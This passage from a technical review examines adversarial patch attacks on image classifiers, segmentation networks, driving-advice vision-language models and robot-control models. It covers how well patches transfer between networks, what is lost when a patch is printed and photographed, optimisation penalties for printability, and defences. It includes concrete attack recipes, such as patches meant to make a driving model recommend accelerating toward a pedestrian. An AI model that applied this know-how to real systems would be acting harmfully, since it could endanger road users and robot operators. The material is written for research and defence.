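Each sticker hurt the performance of the network it was trained on, but affected the other networks almost exactly as much as a sticker of random noise did. Across all 42 pairings of a sticker with a network it wasn't trained on, the largest drop beyond that caused by the random sticker was 0.23 points. This occurred on PIDNet-S, with a sticker trained on PIDNet-M, a larger version of the same design.

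This is little evidence that stickers transfer less well to transformers in particular, because they didn't transfer between convolutional networks either. Training on a single network probably contributed to the failure. Segmentation is also a hard test for a small sticker, which has to change the labels of pixels it doesn't cover. In Shekhar and colleagues' examples, errors in convolutional networks stayed near the sticker, while errors in SegFormer reached distant parts of the scene, as one would expect with attention.

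Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *OmniPatch*, got better transfer from an ensemble of both kinds of network. They optimised a sticker of the same size on SegFormer alone, then on SegFormer and PIDNet-S together. In the joint stage, they added a term to the loss that rewards a high cosine between the two networks' gradients, to keep the networks from pulling the sticker in conflicting directions. On four unseen convolutional networks, the scores fell well below those with a random sticker:

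| Unseen network | Random sticker | OmniPatch |
|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-M | 86.2 | 73.9 |
| PIDNet-L | 90.0 | 75.3 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 70.6 | 64.1 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.5 | 60.4 |

The two PIDNets, which are from the same family as a training network, lost the most. Some of the improvement over the earlier stickers may come from placement, because Aggarwal and colleagues put their sticker where SegFormer was least certain of its labels, usually around poles. Their figures for a competing sticker trained on PIDNet-S are identical to those of Shekhar and colleagues, who always used the centre of the picture. When Aggarwal and colleagues compared placements, uncertain regions worked better than the centre or random positions. They also tested no unseen transformer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the sticker would transfer to one.

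### Models that give driving advice

A vision-language model takes a picture and text as input and answers in words. Its visual encoder, usually a transformer, turns the picture into tokens. A connecting layer converts these into a form that a language model can process, and the language model generates the answer. Two vision-language models can share an encoder but have different language models, or the reverse.

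Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested three models that recommend driving actions: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. In a simulator, they put stickers on a bus shelter beside a crosswalk and on a billboard beside a highway. The crosswalk sticker was meant to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian. The optimiser used no gradients. It tried small random changes, compared each answer with a dangerous target sentence, and adjusted the sticker accordingly, with about 6,000 queries per sticker. These are the success rates at the crosswalk, in percent:

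| Sticker made on | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

The paper's headline result is a transfer rate of 73 to 91 percent, which is a sticker's success rate on another model divided by its success rate on the model it was made for. For example, the sticker made for Dolphins succeeded 76.0 percent of the time on Dolphins and 58.3 percent of the time on OmniDrive, so its transfer rate is 77 percent.

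Fernandez and colleagues conclude that the visual encoder is the main reason stickers transfer, partly because OmniDrive, whose encoder differs from the other two models', seemed slightly better protected. But that difference comes from an arithmetic error. By their own definition, the LeapVAD sticker's transfer rate on OmniDrive is 72.1/71.7, or 101 percent. The paper gives 85 percent, which is the result of dividing 72.1 by OmniDrive's 84.4 instead. With the correct figure, OmniDrive has the highest average incoming transfer rate, at 89 percent, compared with 82 for Dolphins and 81 for LeapVAD. Fernandez and colleagues also attribute 77 to 82 percent of the vulnerability to the encoder, but don't explain how they calculated these shares.

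A larger problem is that Fernandez and colleagues didn't test a random sticker for comparison. They recorded how often each model gave unsafe advice with no sticker in view, but they don't report the rates. If a model often recommends maintaining speed near a crosswalk even without a sticker, every figure in its column overstates the sticker's effect. The results are compatible with strong transfer, but they don't establish how much of the unsafe advice the optimised patterns caused.

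### Four relatives of CLIP

CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. It can classify a picture by finding the class name that matches it best, and many vision-language models use its visual encoder. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, attacked CLIP and three later models of the same type. All four were vision transformers that they had first adapted to infrared pictures with the same data.

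Their sticker is a grid of curved lines, placed on a person in the picture, with sides a quarter of the person's height. The attack succeeds if the model chooses any of 79 classes other than "person". The optimiser needs the encoder's output but not its weights or gradients. The table shows the success rates in percent. The last row comes from a separate test in which the lines were arranged at random:

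| Sticker made on | OpenAI CLIP | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 94.3 | 14.5 | 51.2 | 14.0 |
| OpenCLIP | 36.8 | 61.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Meta-CLIP | 9.4 | 9.9 | 34.3 | 12.3 |
| EVA-CLIP | 46.6 | 5.7 | 19.5 | 48.3 |
| Random arrangement | 5.3 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

On average, the stickers succeeded 60 percent of the time on the model they were made for and 21 percent of the time on the others. Most of the success rates on other models are well above those for random lines, so the transfer is real, but it is uneven. The paper's averages make the transfer look stronger because they include the source model. For the OpenAI CLIP sticker, the average is 43 percent with the source model and 27 percent without it.

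OpenAI CLIP and Meta-CLIP have encoders of the same design and size, but the sticker made for OpenAI CLIP transferred far better to Meta-CLIP (51 percent) than the Meta-CLIP sticker did to OpenAI CLIP (9 percent). The OpenAI CLIP sticker even worked better on Meta-CLIP than the sticker made for that model, which suggests that the search on Meta-CLIP found a poor solution. A low transfer rate may therefore mean that the sticker was weak, not that the two models have little in common.

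Hu and colleagues also tested models that describe pictures. Four of these used OpenAI CLIP's encoder, and the sticker lowered their captions' accuracy scores, as graded by a language model, by 15 to 19 points out of 100. Pairing a vulnerable encoder with a different language model evidently offers little protection. Two models with EVA-CLIP's encoder lost 18 and 20 points, but the paper doesn't make clear whether they were tested with the same sticker.

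### Robots that inherit a weakness

The best evidence on the encoder's role comes from robot control, because the experiments include random stickers and several source models. A vision-language-action model takes a camera picture and an instruction and outputs a robot's next movement. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning a public vision-language model. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker who has only the public model can make a sticker that works on the robot model.

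Their main target was OpenVLA, which is descended from a public model called Prismatic-7B. They optimised the sticker to change the visual tokens that Prismatic's language model receives. The loss compares each token with the one from the same position in the clean picture and pushes the two apart. It covers the whole grid, so the sticker has to affect tokens far beyond its outline. The finished sticker covered 5 percent of the camera picture, at random positions, while the robot attempted tasks in a simulator. The table gives the share of tasks that OpenVLA completed:

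| Sticker | What the source model shares with OpenVLA | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.8% |
| Plain grey | – | 48.2% |
| Random noise | – | 49.0% |
| Made on Prismatic-7B | Visual encoder and language model | 35.5% |
| Made on LLaVA-1.5 | Language model | 44.6% |
| Made on PaliGemma-3B | Part of the encoder's design | 49.0% |

The Prismatic sticker lowered the success rate by 33 points, but random noise alone lowered it by 20, so optimisation accounts for about 13 points. A refined version, which also suppressed signs of the objects named in the instruction, reached 33.2 percent. On UniVLA, which is also derived from Prismatic, the success rate was 93 percent without a sticker, 68 percent with random noise and 48 percent with the simpler optimised sticker.

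LLaVA-1.5 and OpenVLA are both built on the language model Llama 2 but have different visual encoders. The LLaVA sticker did only 4 points more damage than random noise, so a shared language model is not enough for strong transfer. Pang and colleagues take the much better result with Prismatic as evidence that the encoder matters more. This is plausible, since the encoder processes the sticker first, but Prismatic is also the only direct ancestor of OpenVLA in the comparison. OpenVLA took its connecting layer and all its starting weights from Prismatic. A source model with OpenVLA's encoder but a different language model would be a cleaner test.

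A sticker can also fail against a model fine-tuned from the one it was made on. The robot model π0.5 is based on PaliGemma, but it completed 93.7 percent of tasks with a sticker made on PaliGemma, compared with 94.6 percent with random noise. Pang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changed PaliGemma's representation too much for the sticker to transfer. They also point out that π0.5 refines each movement in many small steps, which may smooth out the disturbance. Random noise hardly affected π0.5, so it may simply be less sensitive to foreign objects in view.

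### How much of a barrier is a different architecture?

Faint perturbations of the whole image that fool transformers can also fool convolutional networks. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) describes an attack that ignores the gradients through the attention weights and, at each step, changes only some of the squares into which the transformer divides the image. Both measures keep the perturbation from fitting one transformer too closely. The tests covered eight transformers and seven convolutional networks, and the paper concludes that the two designs may differ less in what they respond to than people suspect.

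Stickers seem to transfer less easily to a different architecture, but they sometimes do. The most direct evidence of this difficulty is the weak effect of the ImageNet-Patch stickers on ViT-B/16, though that is only one transformer, and the stickers were trained on three older convolutional networks. A shared architecture doesn't guarantee transfer, since the segmentation stickers failed as completely between two sizes of PIDNet as between PIDNet and SegFormer. In the robot tests, the successful stickers came from a model whose trained weights the target had inherited. A product built on a public encoder may therefore be more vulnerable than one that uses the same architecture trained from scratch, although none of these studies compared the two directly.

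Most of this evidence concerns tasks other than ImageNet classification, and for most of the attacks, any error or failed task counted as a success, such as a robot dropping a cup or a network mislabeling part of a road. These results give little indication of how often a sticker trained on ResNet50, VGG and Inception would make a vision transformer answer "toaster".

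## What is lost when a sticker is printed and photographed?

Researchers usually test stickers by pasting them into image files, where the colours reach the classifier almost unchanged. A printed sticker reaches the classifier only as part of a photograph.

Brown and colleagues printed the toaster sticker in 2017 with a standard colour printer. Without the sticker, VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97 percent confidence. With the printed sticker on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99 percent confidence. VGG16 was in the training ensemble, so the demonstration shows that the sticker can still work after printing, but doesn't show that it fools models it wasn't trained on.

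Brown and colleagues also pointed Demitasse, an unrelated image-recognition app for phones, at the printed sticker. The sticker fooled the app only when it filled much of the view, more than it did in the banana photograph. They suggest that it worked less well because they hadn't optimised it for printing. Poor transfer could also explain the result, and the two explanations can't be separated without testing the digital file on the app. Brown and colleagues advise users to keep the sticker within 20 degrees of upright, close to the 22.5-degree limit on random rotations in their training code.

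The sticker can lose something at each step between the file and the classifier:

| Step | What the sticker loses |
|---|---|
| Printing | Colours that the printer's inks can't produce |
| Paper | Contrast, especially where a glossy surface reflects a lamp |
| Lighting | Its exact colours, through shadows and tinted light |
| Distance | Size in the picture, and fine detail |
| Viewing angle | Width or height, because the camera sees it foreshortened |
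| Lens | Fine detail, if the camera moves or is out of focus |
| Camera processing | Exact colours and detail, through colour correction, noise reduction and compression |
| Resizing to 224 or 299 pixels | More detail, because several camera pixels become one |

Printing and photographing a sticker can together remove much of its effect. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) describes stickers that lowered object detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66 when pasted digitally, but only to 0.90 when printed, which is less than a quarter of the digital drop.

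### Colours, paper and light

The same paper reports that 99.34 percent of pixels differed between the digital and printed stickers, but this figure doesn't show how large the differences were. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured the size of colour differences by printing a chart of 216 colours, scanning it and comparing each colour with the one they had requested. The median difference was 14.4 on a scale where people can barely notice a difference of 1. The printed colours were also 46 percent less vivid on average.

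One would expect such a restricted palette to weaken an attack. To find out, Shrestha and colleagues optimised two stickers for vehicle roofs, meant to hide the vehicle from networks that analyse aerial pictures. One sticker could use colours spaced evenly over the whole digital range, the other only colours from the printed chart. All other settings were the same. The table shows how often networks missed a vehicle they had otherwise found, averaged over three training runs:

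| Attacked network | Unoptimised design | Evenly spaced colours | Printable colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B0 (in training) | 0.1% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| DeepLabv3-R101 (unseen) | 17.3% | 65.5% | 77.5% |
| CLIPSeg, asked to find "a car" (unseen) | 32.6% | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| YOLOv8n (unseen) | 3.7% | 6.2% | 4.4% |

Limiting the sticker to printable colours made it more effective against some networks and less effective against others. These tests used rendered pictures, so the sticker made without this limit kept colours that the printer couldn't have produced. A real print of it would probably do worse.

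Shrestha and colleagues suspected that using muted colours, or fewer colours, made the optimisation easier. Tests of eleven more stickers gave evidence against both ideas. More vivid palettes worked about as well on SegFormer-B0, and success showed no trend between 3 and 32 colours. But three palettes that had the same number of colours and similar lightness and vividness, and differed mainly in hue, had success rates of 3.5, 11.3 and 13.6 percent. Hue evidently matters, though nobody has explained why.

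Paper and lighting change the colours again. Suppose a bright area of the sticker sends 0.9 units of light to the camera and a dark area sends 0.1. If a lamp's reflection adds 0.3 to both, the ratio between them falls from 9:1 to 3:1. Matte paper spreads the reflection out, but it can't prevent shadows or coloured light. In Shrestha and colleagues' renders, success on SegFormer-B0 varied only from 10.8 to 17.4 percent across evening, midday and morning. All of these scenes had clear weather, so the results are weak evidence of how a sticker would perform under a lamp indoors.

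### How quickly a sticker shrinks

Distance is easier to calculate. If a camera faces an object of width L at distance d, the object's width in pixels is

w = fL/d

where f is the focal length expressed in pixels. For a picture W pixels wide and a horizontal field of view of angle φ,

f = (W/2) / tan(φ/2)

With a field of view of 60 degrees and a picture resized to 224 pixels, f is 112/0.577, or 194 pixels. For a 299-pixel picture it is 259. A square sticker 20 centimetres wide, about the width of a sheet of A4 paper, then shrinks as follows:

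| Distance | Width in a 224-pixel picture | Width in a 299-pixel picture | Share of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 78 pixels | 104 pixels | 12% |
| 1 m | 39 pixels | 52 pixels | 3% |
| 2 m | 19 pixels | 26 pixels | 0.75% |
| 4 m | 10 pixels | 13 pixels | 0.19% |

Doubling the distance halves the sticker's width in the image and quarters its area. The sticker has to be within 78 centimetres of the camera to match the 50-pixel stickers of ImageNet-Patch. At 10 metres, an attacker would need a sticker 2.6 metres wide. These figures assume that the program resizes the whole frame. The sticker appears larger if the program first crops the picture to its middle, or if the camera has a narrower field of view.

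A sticker that covers fewer pixels also carries less detail. Shrestha and colleagues express this as

ρ = Rg/s

where the sticker has R pixels along a side of s metres, and each pixel of the photograph covers g metres of the scene. The result, ρ, is the number of sticker pixels, counted along one side, that fall within one pixel of the photograph. Their sticker had 256 pixels across 2 metres, and each pixel of the aerial picture covered 5.6 centimetres, which gives a ρ of 7.2. Each pixel of the picture therefore averaged about 51 pixels of the sticker. The toaster sticker would fare similarly, since its master copy is 299 pixels wide. If someone printed it 20 centimetres wide and photographed it from 1 metre, each pixel of a 224-pixel picture would average about 59 of its pixels.

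Averaging destroys some patterns and spares others. If black and white pixels alternate, shrinking the pattern to half its width turns it grey, but a broad black stripe next to a broad white one remains visible. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, use this to make stickers that hide people from object detectors. At every training step, their program groups pixels that are close in position and colour, measuring the distance between a pixel and the centre of a group as

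D = √(ω·D_s² + D_c²)

D_s is the distance in position, D_c is the distance in colour, and ω sets how much position counts. Each pixel then takes the average colour of its group. The gradient passes back through this averaging, so training changes the colour of the whole group at once.

They trained the stickers on the detector YOLOv2 and measured its average precision, a score for how accurately and completely it finds people. In this test, 100 means that it found the same people as without a sticker, so a lower score means a stronger attack:

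| Digitally pasted sticker | YOLOv2 score |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 92.2 |
| Standard method | 25.0 |
| Pixels grouped only after training | 30.6 |
| Pixels grouped during training, two versions | 22.2 and 16.3 |

Grouping the pixels made the attack stronger only when it was done during training. However, stickers with fewer than about 1,000 groups worked poorly, so an attacker can't remove all the detail.

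For the physical tests, Bagley and colleagues showed the stickers on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures. This let them swap stickers without moving anything, but it left out the losses from ink and paper. The grouped stickers beat the standard one at most distances between 2 and 9 metres. All the trained stickers tended to weaken with distance, though with large, unexplained jumps.

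### Seeing the sticker from the side

Photographing a sticker from an angle multiplies its width in the image by roughly the cosine of that angle. The 39-pixel sticker in the example would be about 19 pixels wide at 60 degrees and 13 at 70, with its height unchanged.

*Patch Attack Invariance* (Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina, 2021) measured how viewing position affects a flat sticker's success. The researchers simulated how the sticker would look from different positions and inserted it digitally into ImageNet pictures. They attacked the same ResNet-50 that they had used to train the stickers, and tried five easy, five medium and five hard target classes. For nearly every class, success fell steeply at about 60 degrees to the side and was close to zero by 70, even when training had included angles of up to 60 degrees.

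The table shows the targeted success rate averaged over all tested positions, including those outside the training range:

| Movement | Training range | Easy classes | Medium classes | Hard classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned sideways | Facing the camera only | 34% | 26% | 6% |
| Turned sideways | Up to 60° | 52% | 47% | 7% |
| Rotated like a wheel | Upright only | 8% | 6% | 1% |
| Rotated like a wheel | All angles | 81% | 49% | 2% |
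| Moved nearer or farther | One distance | 31% | 22% | 4% |
| Moved nearer or farther | Widest range | 67% | 57% | 20% |

The averages for sideways turns cover angles up to 90 degrees in each direction. A sticker that always worked up to 60 degrees and never beyond would score 67 percent, so 52 percent is a fairly good result. Rotating the sticker like a wheel is less of a problem because it doesn't make the sticker look smaller in the photo. Training on a wider range of either kind of turn helps little if the attacker chooses a hard target class.

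The simulation left out printing, lighting and colour changes. The angles at which the stickers failed are probably still a reasonable guide for printed stickers, because foreshortening affects a print in the same way. Shrestha and colleagues found a similar limit for their aerial sticker, which never succeeded on SegFormer-B0 when viewed from more than 60 degrees off the vertical.

### Preparing a sticker for printing

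Attackers have three standard remedies. The first is expectation over transformation, which trains the sticker at random positions, sizes and angles. This lowers the sticker's highest success rate. In the wheel-rotation test of Lennon and colleagues, stickers for medium classes that were trained only upright succeeded almost every time when shown upright. Those trained at all angles succeeded in roughly 40 to 80 percent of cases, whatever the angle.

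The second remedy is a printability penalty, introduced by Sharif and colleagues for their eyeglass frames. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), they printed a palette containing a fifth of the digital colour range, photographed it, and treated the colours in the photograph as printable. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) gives the penalty in this form:

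NPS(p) = Σ_{c∈p} min_{k∈C} ‖c − k‖²

NPS stands for non-printability score, c is the colour of one pixel in the sticker p, and C is the set of printable colours. Each pixel adds the squared distance between its colour and the nearest printable colour to the score, so a pixel with a printable colour adds nothing. If a pixel is pure red, (1, 0, 0), and the nearest printable colour is (0.8, 0.15, 0.15), the pixel adds 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.0225, or 0.085.

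The penalty for unprintable colours restricts the optimiser's choices, and the list of printable colours is valid only for one combination of printer, paper and camera. But the penalty doesn't always weaken the digital attack. Bagley and colleagues found that the standard sticker was less effective when trained without it, with YOLOv2 scoring 44.6 instead of 25.0.

The third remedy is a smoothness penalty, also from Sharif and colleagues, which discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. It is called total variation:

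TV(p) = Σ_{i,j} √((p_{i,j} − p_{i+1,j})² + (p_{i,j} − p_{i,j+1})²)

Here p_{i,j} is the value of the pixel in column i and row j. A pixel with the same value as the next pixel across and the next one down adds 0 to the penalty. In a checkerboard of zeros and ones, each pixel away from the edges adds √2. The penalty therefore favours large, even areas and gradual transitions, which survive blurring and resizing better than a checkerboard. *Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems* (2022) notes that the penalty slows the optimisation and lowers white-box success in digital tests.

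An attacker who uses all three remedies minimises

average attack loss over random transformations + a·NPS(p) + b·TV(p)

where a and b set the strength of the penalties. If they are too high, the optimiser produces a smooth, printable picture that fools nothing.

*TRAP* (2026), which attacks robot-control models, corrects the colours differently. The attacker prints a colour board, photographs it, and trains a small network to predict how each digital colour will look in the photograph. The optimisation then uses the predicted colours, so it can account for the distortion instead of avoiding every colour that would change.

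Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, compared the three standard remedies in realistic three-dimensional scenes that they reconstructed from photographs and could render from new viewpoints. Without random transformations, the stickers hardly worked outside the view they were made for. Strong transformations widened the working range considerably, and nearly all of the benefit came from changes in position, size and perspective. Random blur, noise and compression did almost nothing on their own. The smoothness penalty helped slightly, and the printability penalty made no consistent difference.

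The last result provides little evidence about printing, however, because a rendered sticker largely keeps its digital colours. The experiment therefore leaves out the problem that the printability penalty is meant to solve. It does show that the penalty weakens the attack only slightly in these scenes.

### Tests with real prints

Yuan and Zhang also printed stickers and attached them to seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book. They took about 305 photographs of each object from different positions. The vision transformer they had used to make the stickers classified 45.3 percent of the photographs as the target class. They made each sticker for one object from one viewpoint, so it didn't have to be universal.

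They then compared the photographs with two kinds of simulation from the same camera positions. One warped the flat sticker and pasted it onto a rendered view, as many digital tests do. The other attached the sticker to the object's surface in the reconstructed scene:

| Distance | Angle | Printed sticker | Pasted flat | Attached in the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
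| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All photographs | | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The overall rates agree quite well, but the flat sticker's results were seriously wrong under some conditions. Close up and at a steep angle, the flat sticker suggested a success rate of 60 percent, but the print almost never worked. The reconstructed scene was much more accurate there, though it overestimated success beyond 3 metres.

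The highest rate in the table is for angles over 45 degrees at 1 to 3 metres, although Yuan and Zhang take the failure at close range as evidence that steep angles defeat a printed sticker. The groups may contain different mixtures of the seven objects, so some of the differences between rows may come from the objects rather than from distance or angle.

Doan, Xue and colleagues achieved the highest success rates for printed stickers on ImageNet classifiers, in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*. To make stickers that look like flowers, they trained an image generator on 945 flower photographs, then adjusted its input until it produced a flower that made a classifier give the target class. In white-box tests on three networks, four of these stickers had targeted success rates of 94 to 95 percent when pasted digitally onto all 50,000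 ImageNet validation pictures.

Doan and colleagues printed their stickers at 300 dots per inch, without correcting for the printer, and filmed them with an iPhone 6S. The network predicted the target class in more than 90 percent of frames, under varying light and from various angles. Doan and colleagues suggest that the stickers are robust because they resemble natural images. Their size probably helps too, since the flowers cover 10 to 20 percent of the picture in the digital tests. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so the result is weaker evidence than the same percentage of separate photographs would be.

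Dutta and Zhang also took no special steps to account for printing, and prints of their nearly invisible stickers succeeded 70 percent of the time on average. Together with the toaster demonstration, these results suggest that an attacker with access to the network often does not need a printability penalty.

Shrestha and colleagues had less success with their aerial sticker. They printed small versions, attached them to die-cast model vehicles and photographed these from above. In 21 photographs within the range of simulated altitudes, the sticker never hid the vehicle from RetinaNet, a detector they had used in training. When an attack fails n times out of n, the 95 percent upper limit for its true success rate is

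p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The sticker failed in all 21 photographs, which puts the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its success rate at 13.3 percent. The simulation had predicted a rate of 12.1 percent, which is below that limit, so the test can't show that printing made the sticker worse. If the true rate were 12.1 percent, 21 independent attempts would all fail about 7 percent of the time. The photographs came from only seven camera positions, which makes the evidence even weaker.

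TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that the researcher drove the car past a surveillance camera in August 2026. The car's pattern and similar patterns for people to wear are attacks on object detectors. They don't show that a print can force a classifier to give a chosen label.

### Printing a sticker for an unseen network

A sticker can lose effectiveness both when it is printed and photographed and when it is used against a network it wasn't designed on. The standard measure of the loss from printing is the destruction rate, the share of successful digital attacks that stop working after someone prints and photographs the picture. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) used it for faint perturbations of whole pictures. If 90 attacks work digitally and 45 of those still work in photographs, the destruction rate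 is 50 percent.

Suppose that printing destroys half of a sticker's successes on its training network, and that the digital sticker fools an unseen network in 10 percent of scenes. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and predict 5 percent for the printed sticker on the unseen network. The correct formula is

Pr(transfers and survives) = Pr(transfers) × Pr(survives | transfers)

The last term is the probability that the attack survives printing in the scenes where it transfers. This term equals the 50 percent measured on the training network only if survival is independent of transfer and equally likely on both networks. Otherwise, the result could be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent.

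The true rate could be higher than the product because the same conditions favour both survival and transfer. Suppose half the photographs are close-ups, in which the sticker survives printing 90 percent of the time and transfers 20 percent of the time. In the distant half, it survives 10 percent of the time and never transfers. The averages are still 50 and 10 percent, and their product is 5 percent. But if survival and transfer are independent within each half, the combined rate is 18 percent for close-ups and 0 for distant photographs, or 9 percent overall.

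Printing and photographing a sticker could reduce its success more on an unseen network than on the training network, because it often fools the unseen network by a narrower margin. For example, the "toaster" score might be 10 points ahead of the next class on the training network and 2 points ahead on the unseen one. If printing and photography reduced both leads by 3 points, "toaster" would still be 7 points ahead on the training network but 1 point behind on the unseen one. If this happened in every photo, the destruction rate would be zero on the training network even though the sticker always failed on the unseen one.

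Few researchers have measured both losses together. Doan and colleagues tested transfer only with digital stickers, and they counted any wrong label as a success. With a flower sticker made for WideResNet50, other networks misclassified more than 60 percent of pictures. With one made for SqueezeNet, WideResNet50 misclassified 36 percent, not far above the 25 to 30 percent measured with random flowers. That 25 to 30 percent includes the errors the network makes without any sticker.

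Bagley and colleagues tested their stickers on unseen detectors both digitally and physically. In the digital test, the stickers reduced the score of YOLOv5n, a small unseen detector, to between 27 and 34, compared with 92 for random noise. The physical results were "not good enough to be reported", even though the stickers were shown on a screen, which avoids the losses from ink and paper.

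## Which defences weaken a transferred sticker?

A sticker fools a classifier only if it reaches the network intact and produces strong features that affect the class scores. Defenders can remove the sticker from the picture, make the network respond to it less strongly, or hide parts of the picture in turn and compare the resulting predictions.

How well a defence seems to work depends heavily on whether the test stickers were designed to beat it. Some researchers use ready-made or transferred stickers, made without the defence in mind. Others optimise new stickers against the network and its defence together, as an informed attacker would. The second test is harder because a defence may rely on features of existing stickers that new ones can lack. It matters for transferred stickers too, because an attacker without access to a network may still know which published defence it uses.

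### Limiting the length of feature vectors

Stickers owe much of their influence to a few very long feature vectors, so Yu and colleagues limit how long a vector can be. They insert a step called feature norm clipping after each block of the network. If f_ij is the feature vector in row i and column j, and m is the average length of all vectors in the map, the step outputs

g_ij = (f_ij / ‖f_ij‖) · min(‖f_ij‖, α·m)

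The fraction keeps the vector's direction, and the second factor sets its length. If 48 of the 49 vectors have length 1 and the one at the sticker has length 20, the average length is 1.39, so with α = 1.1 the limit is 1.53. The sticker's vector is shortened from 20 to 1.53. It still points towards "toaster", but it now has little more influence than its neighbours.

The step has no weights to train. Defenders can add it to a finished network, then run training pictures through to update the averages that the network uses to normalise its features. In ResNet-50 it adds about 5 percent to the computation. Yu and colleagues tested it with toaster stickers covering 5 percent of the picture, made by the 2017 method and optimised on the clipped network itself:

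| Network | No sticker, no clipping | No sticker, clipping | Sticker, no clipping | Sticker, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.3% | 0.3% | 59.6% |
| Inception v3 | 77.9% | 74.3% | 0.4% | 59.6% |
| MobileNet v2 | 71.6% | 65.5% | 4.7% | 49.5% |

Clipping lowers accuracy on clean pictures by 3 to 6 points, presumably because ordinary objects also produce some long vectors. It restores most of the accuracy lost under attack. Part of the remaining gap may come from stickers covering the object, but there was no test with random stickers to measure this. Transferred stickers were not tested either. They should do less damage than stickers optimised on the clipped network, so the figures in the last column probably overstate the damage an attacker without access to the network could do.

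### Training on stickers that keep changing

Another way to change the network is to train it on stickered pictures with the correct labels. A fixed set of stickers isn't enough, because the network learns to ignore those and stays vulnerable to others. Optimising a new universal sticker for every training step would take far too long.

Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, solve this by keeping a store of 1,000 stickers and updating them along with the network. For each training picture, their program does the following:

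1. It draws five stickers from the store and picks the one that causes the highest loss.
2. It improves that sticker with five gradient steps towards the sticker's own target class.
3. It trains the network to label the stickered picture correctly.
4. It moves the stored sticker a quarter of the way towards the improved version.

Each sticker keeps the same target class throughout training, which prevents the stored stickers from all exploiting the same weakness. The method takes about as much compute as ordinary adversarial training.

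The tests used Tiny ImageNet, whose pictures are only 64 pixels wide, and stickers that covered 14 percent of the picture. The last column gives the lowest accuracy across four kinds of attack, three of which optimised stickers on the defended network:

| Training | No sticker | Transferred stickers | Worst of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 3% | 2% |
| Standard adversarial training | 57% | 17% | 6% |
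| Shared adversarial training | 58% | 33% | 6% |
| Universal adversarial training | 49% | 12% | 9% |
| Meta adversarial training | 59% | 55% | 53% |

Shared adversarial training, which optimises one perturbation for a whole batch of pictures, looks moderately useful against transferred stickers but nearly useless against the worst attack. Testing with transferred stickers alone would not have revealed that weakness. Universal adversarial training, which keeps updating a single sticker, held accuracy at 41 percent against stickers that started from random noise, but at only 9 percent against those that started from a piece of a real picture.

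Meta adversarial training did well in both kinds of test and even raised accuracy on clean pictures. Whether this carries over to full-size ImageNet pictures is unknown. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s almost never gave the target class in the ImageNet-Patch tests, but they had trained on faint perturbations instead of stickers, so their results don't answer the question.

### Finding the sticker first

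Defenders who can't change the network can look for the sticker and remove it. Yu and colleagues tested two early methods of doing this on ResNet-50. One masks the region that most influences the network's answer. In a picture without a sticker, that region is often the object itself, and the method reduced accuracy on such pictures from 76.1 to 42.4 percent. The other method smooths areas where colours change abruptly. Accuracy without a sticker was 69.8 percent with this method, but it was 1 percent against stickers designed with the smoothing in mind.

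SpaNN, the 2025 detector by Byrd Victorica and colleagues, only flags pictures that appear to contain a sticker. It adds up the channels of the first convolutional layer's feature map to get one number per cell, then marks every cell that reaches a given fraction of the highest value. Many detectors use a single threshold, which has to suit the network and the pictures, but SpaNN uses 20, from 0 to 95 percent. At each threshold it groups neighbouring marked cells into clusters and records four numbers: how many cells it marked, how many clusters they form, the average distance between cells in a cluster, and how much that distance varies. A small network then uses these 80 numbers to classify the picture as containing a sticker or not.

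The detector SpaNN correctly distinguished attacked from clean ImageNet pictures 96.7 percent of the time when the attacked pictures had one 32-pixel sticker that had fooled ResNet-50. With four stickers it was correct 97.3 percent of the time, although it had trained only on single stickers. On stickers that had failed to fool the network, it scored 96.4 percent, compared with 59.2 percent for a competing detector that looks for a change in the network's answer.

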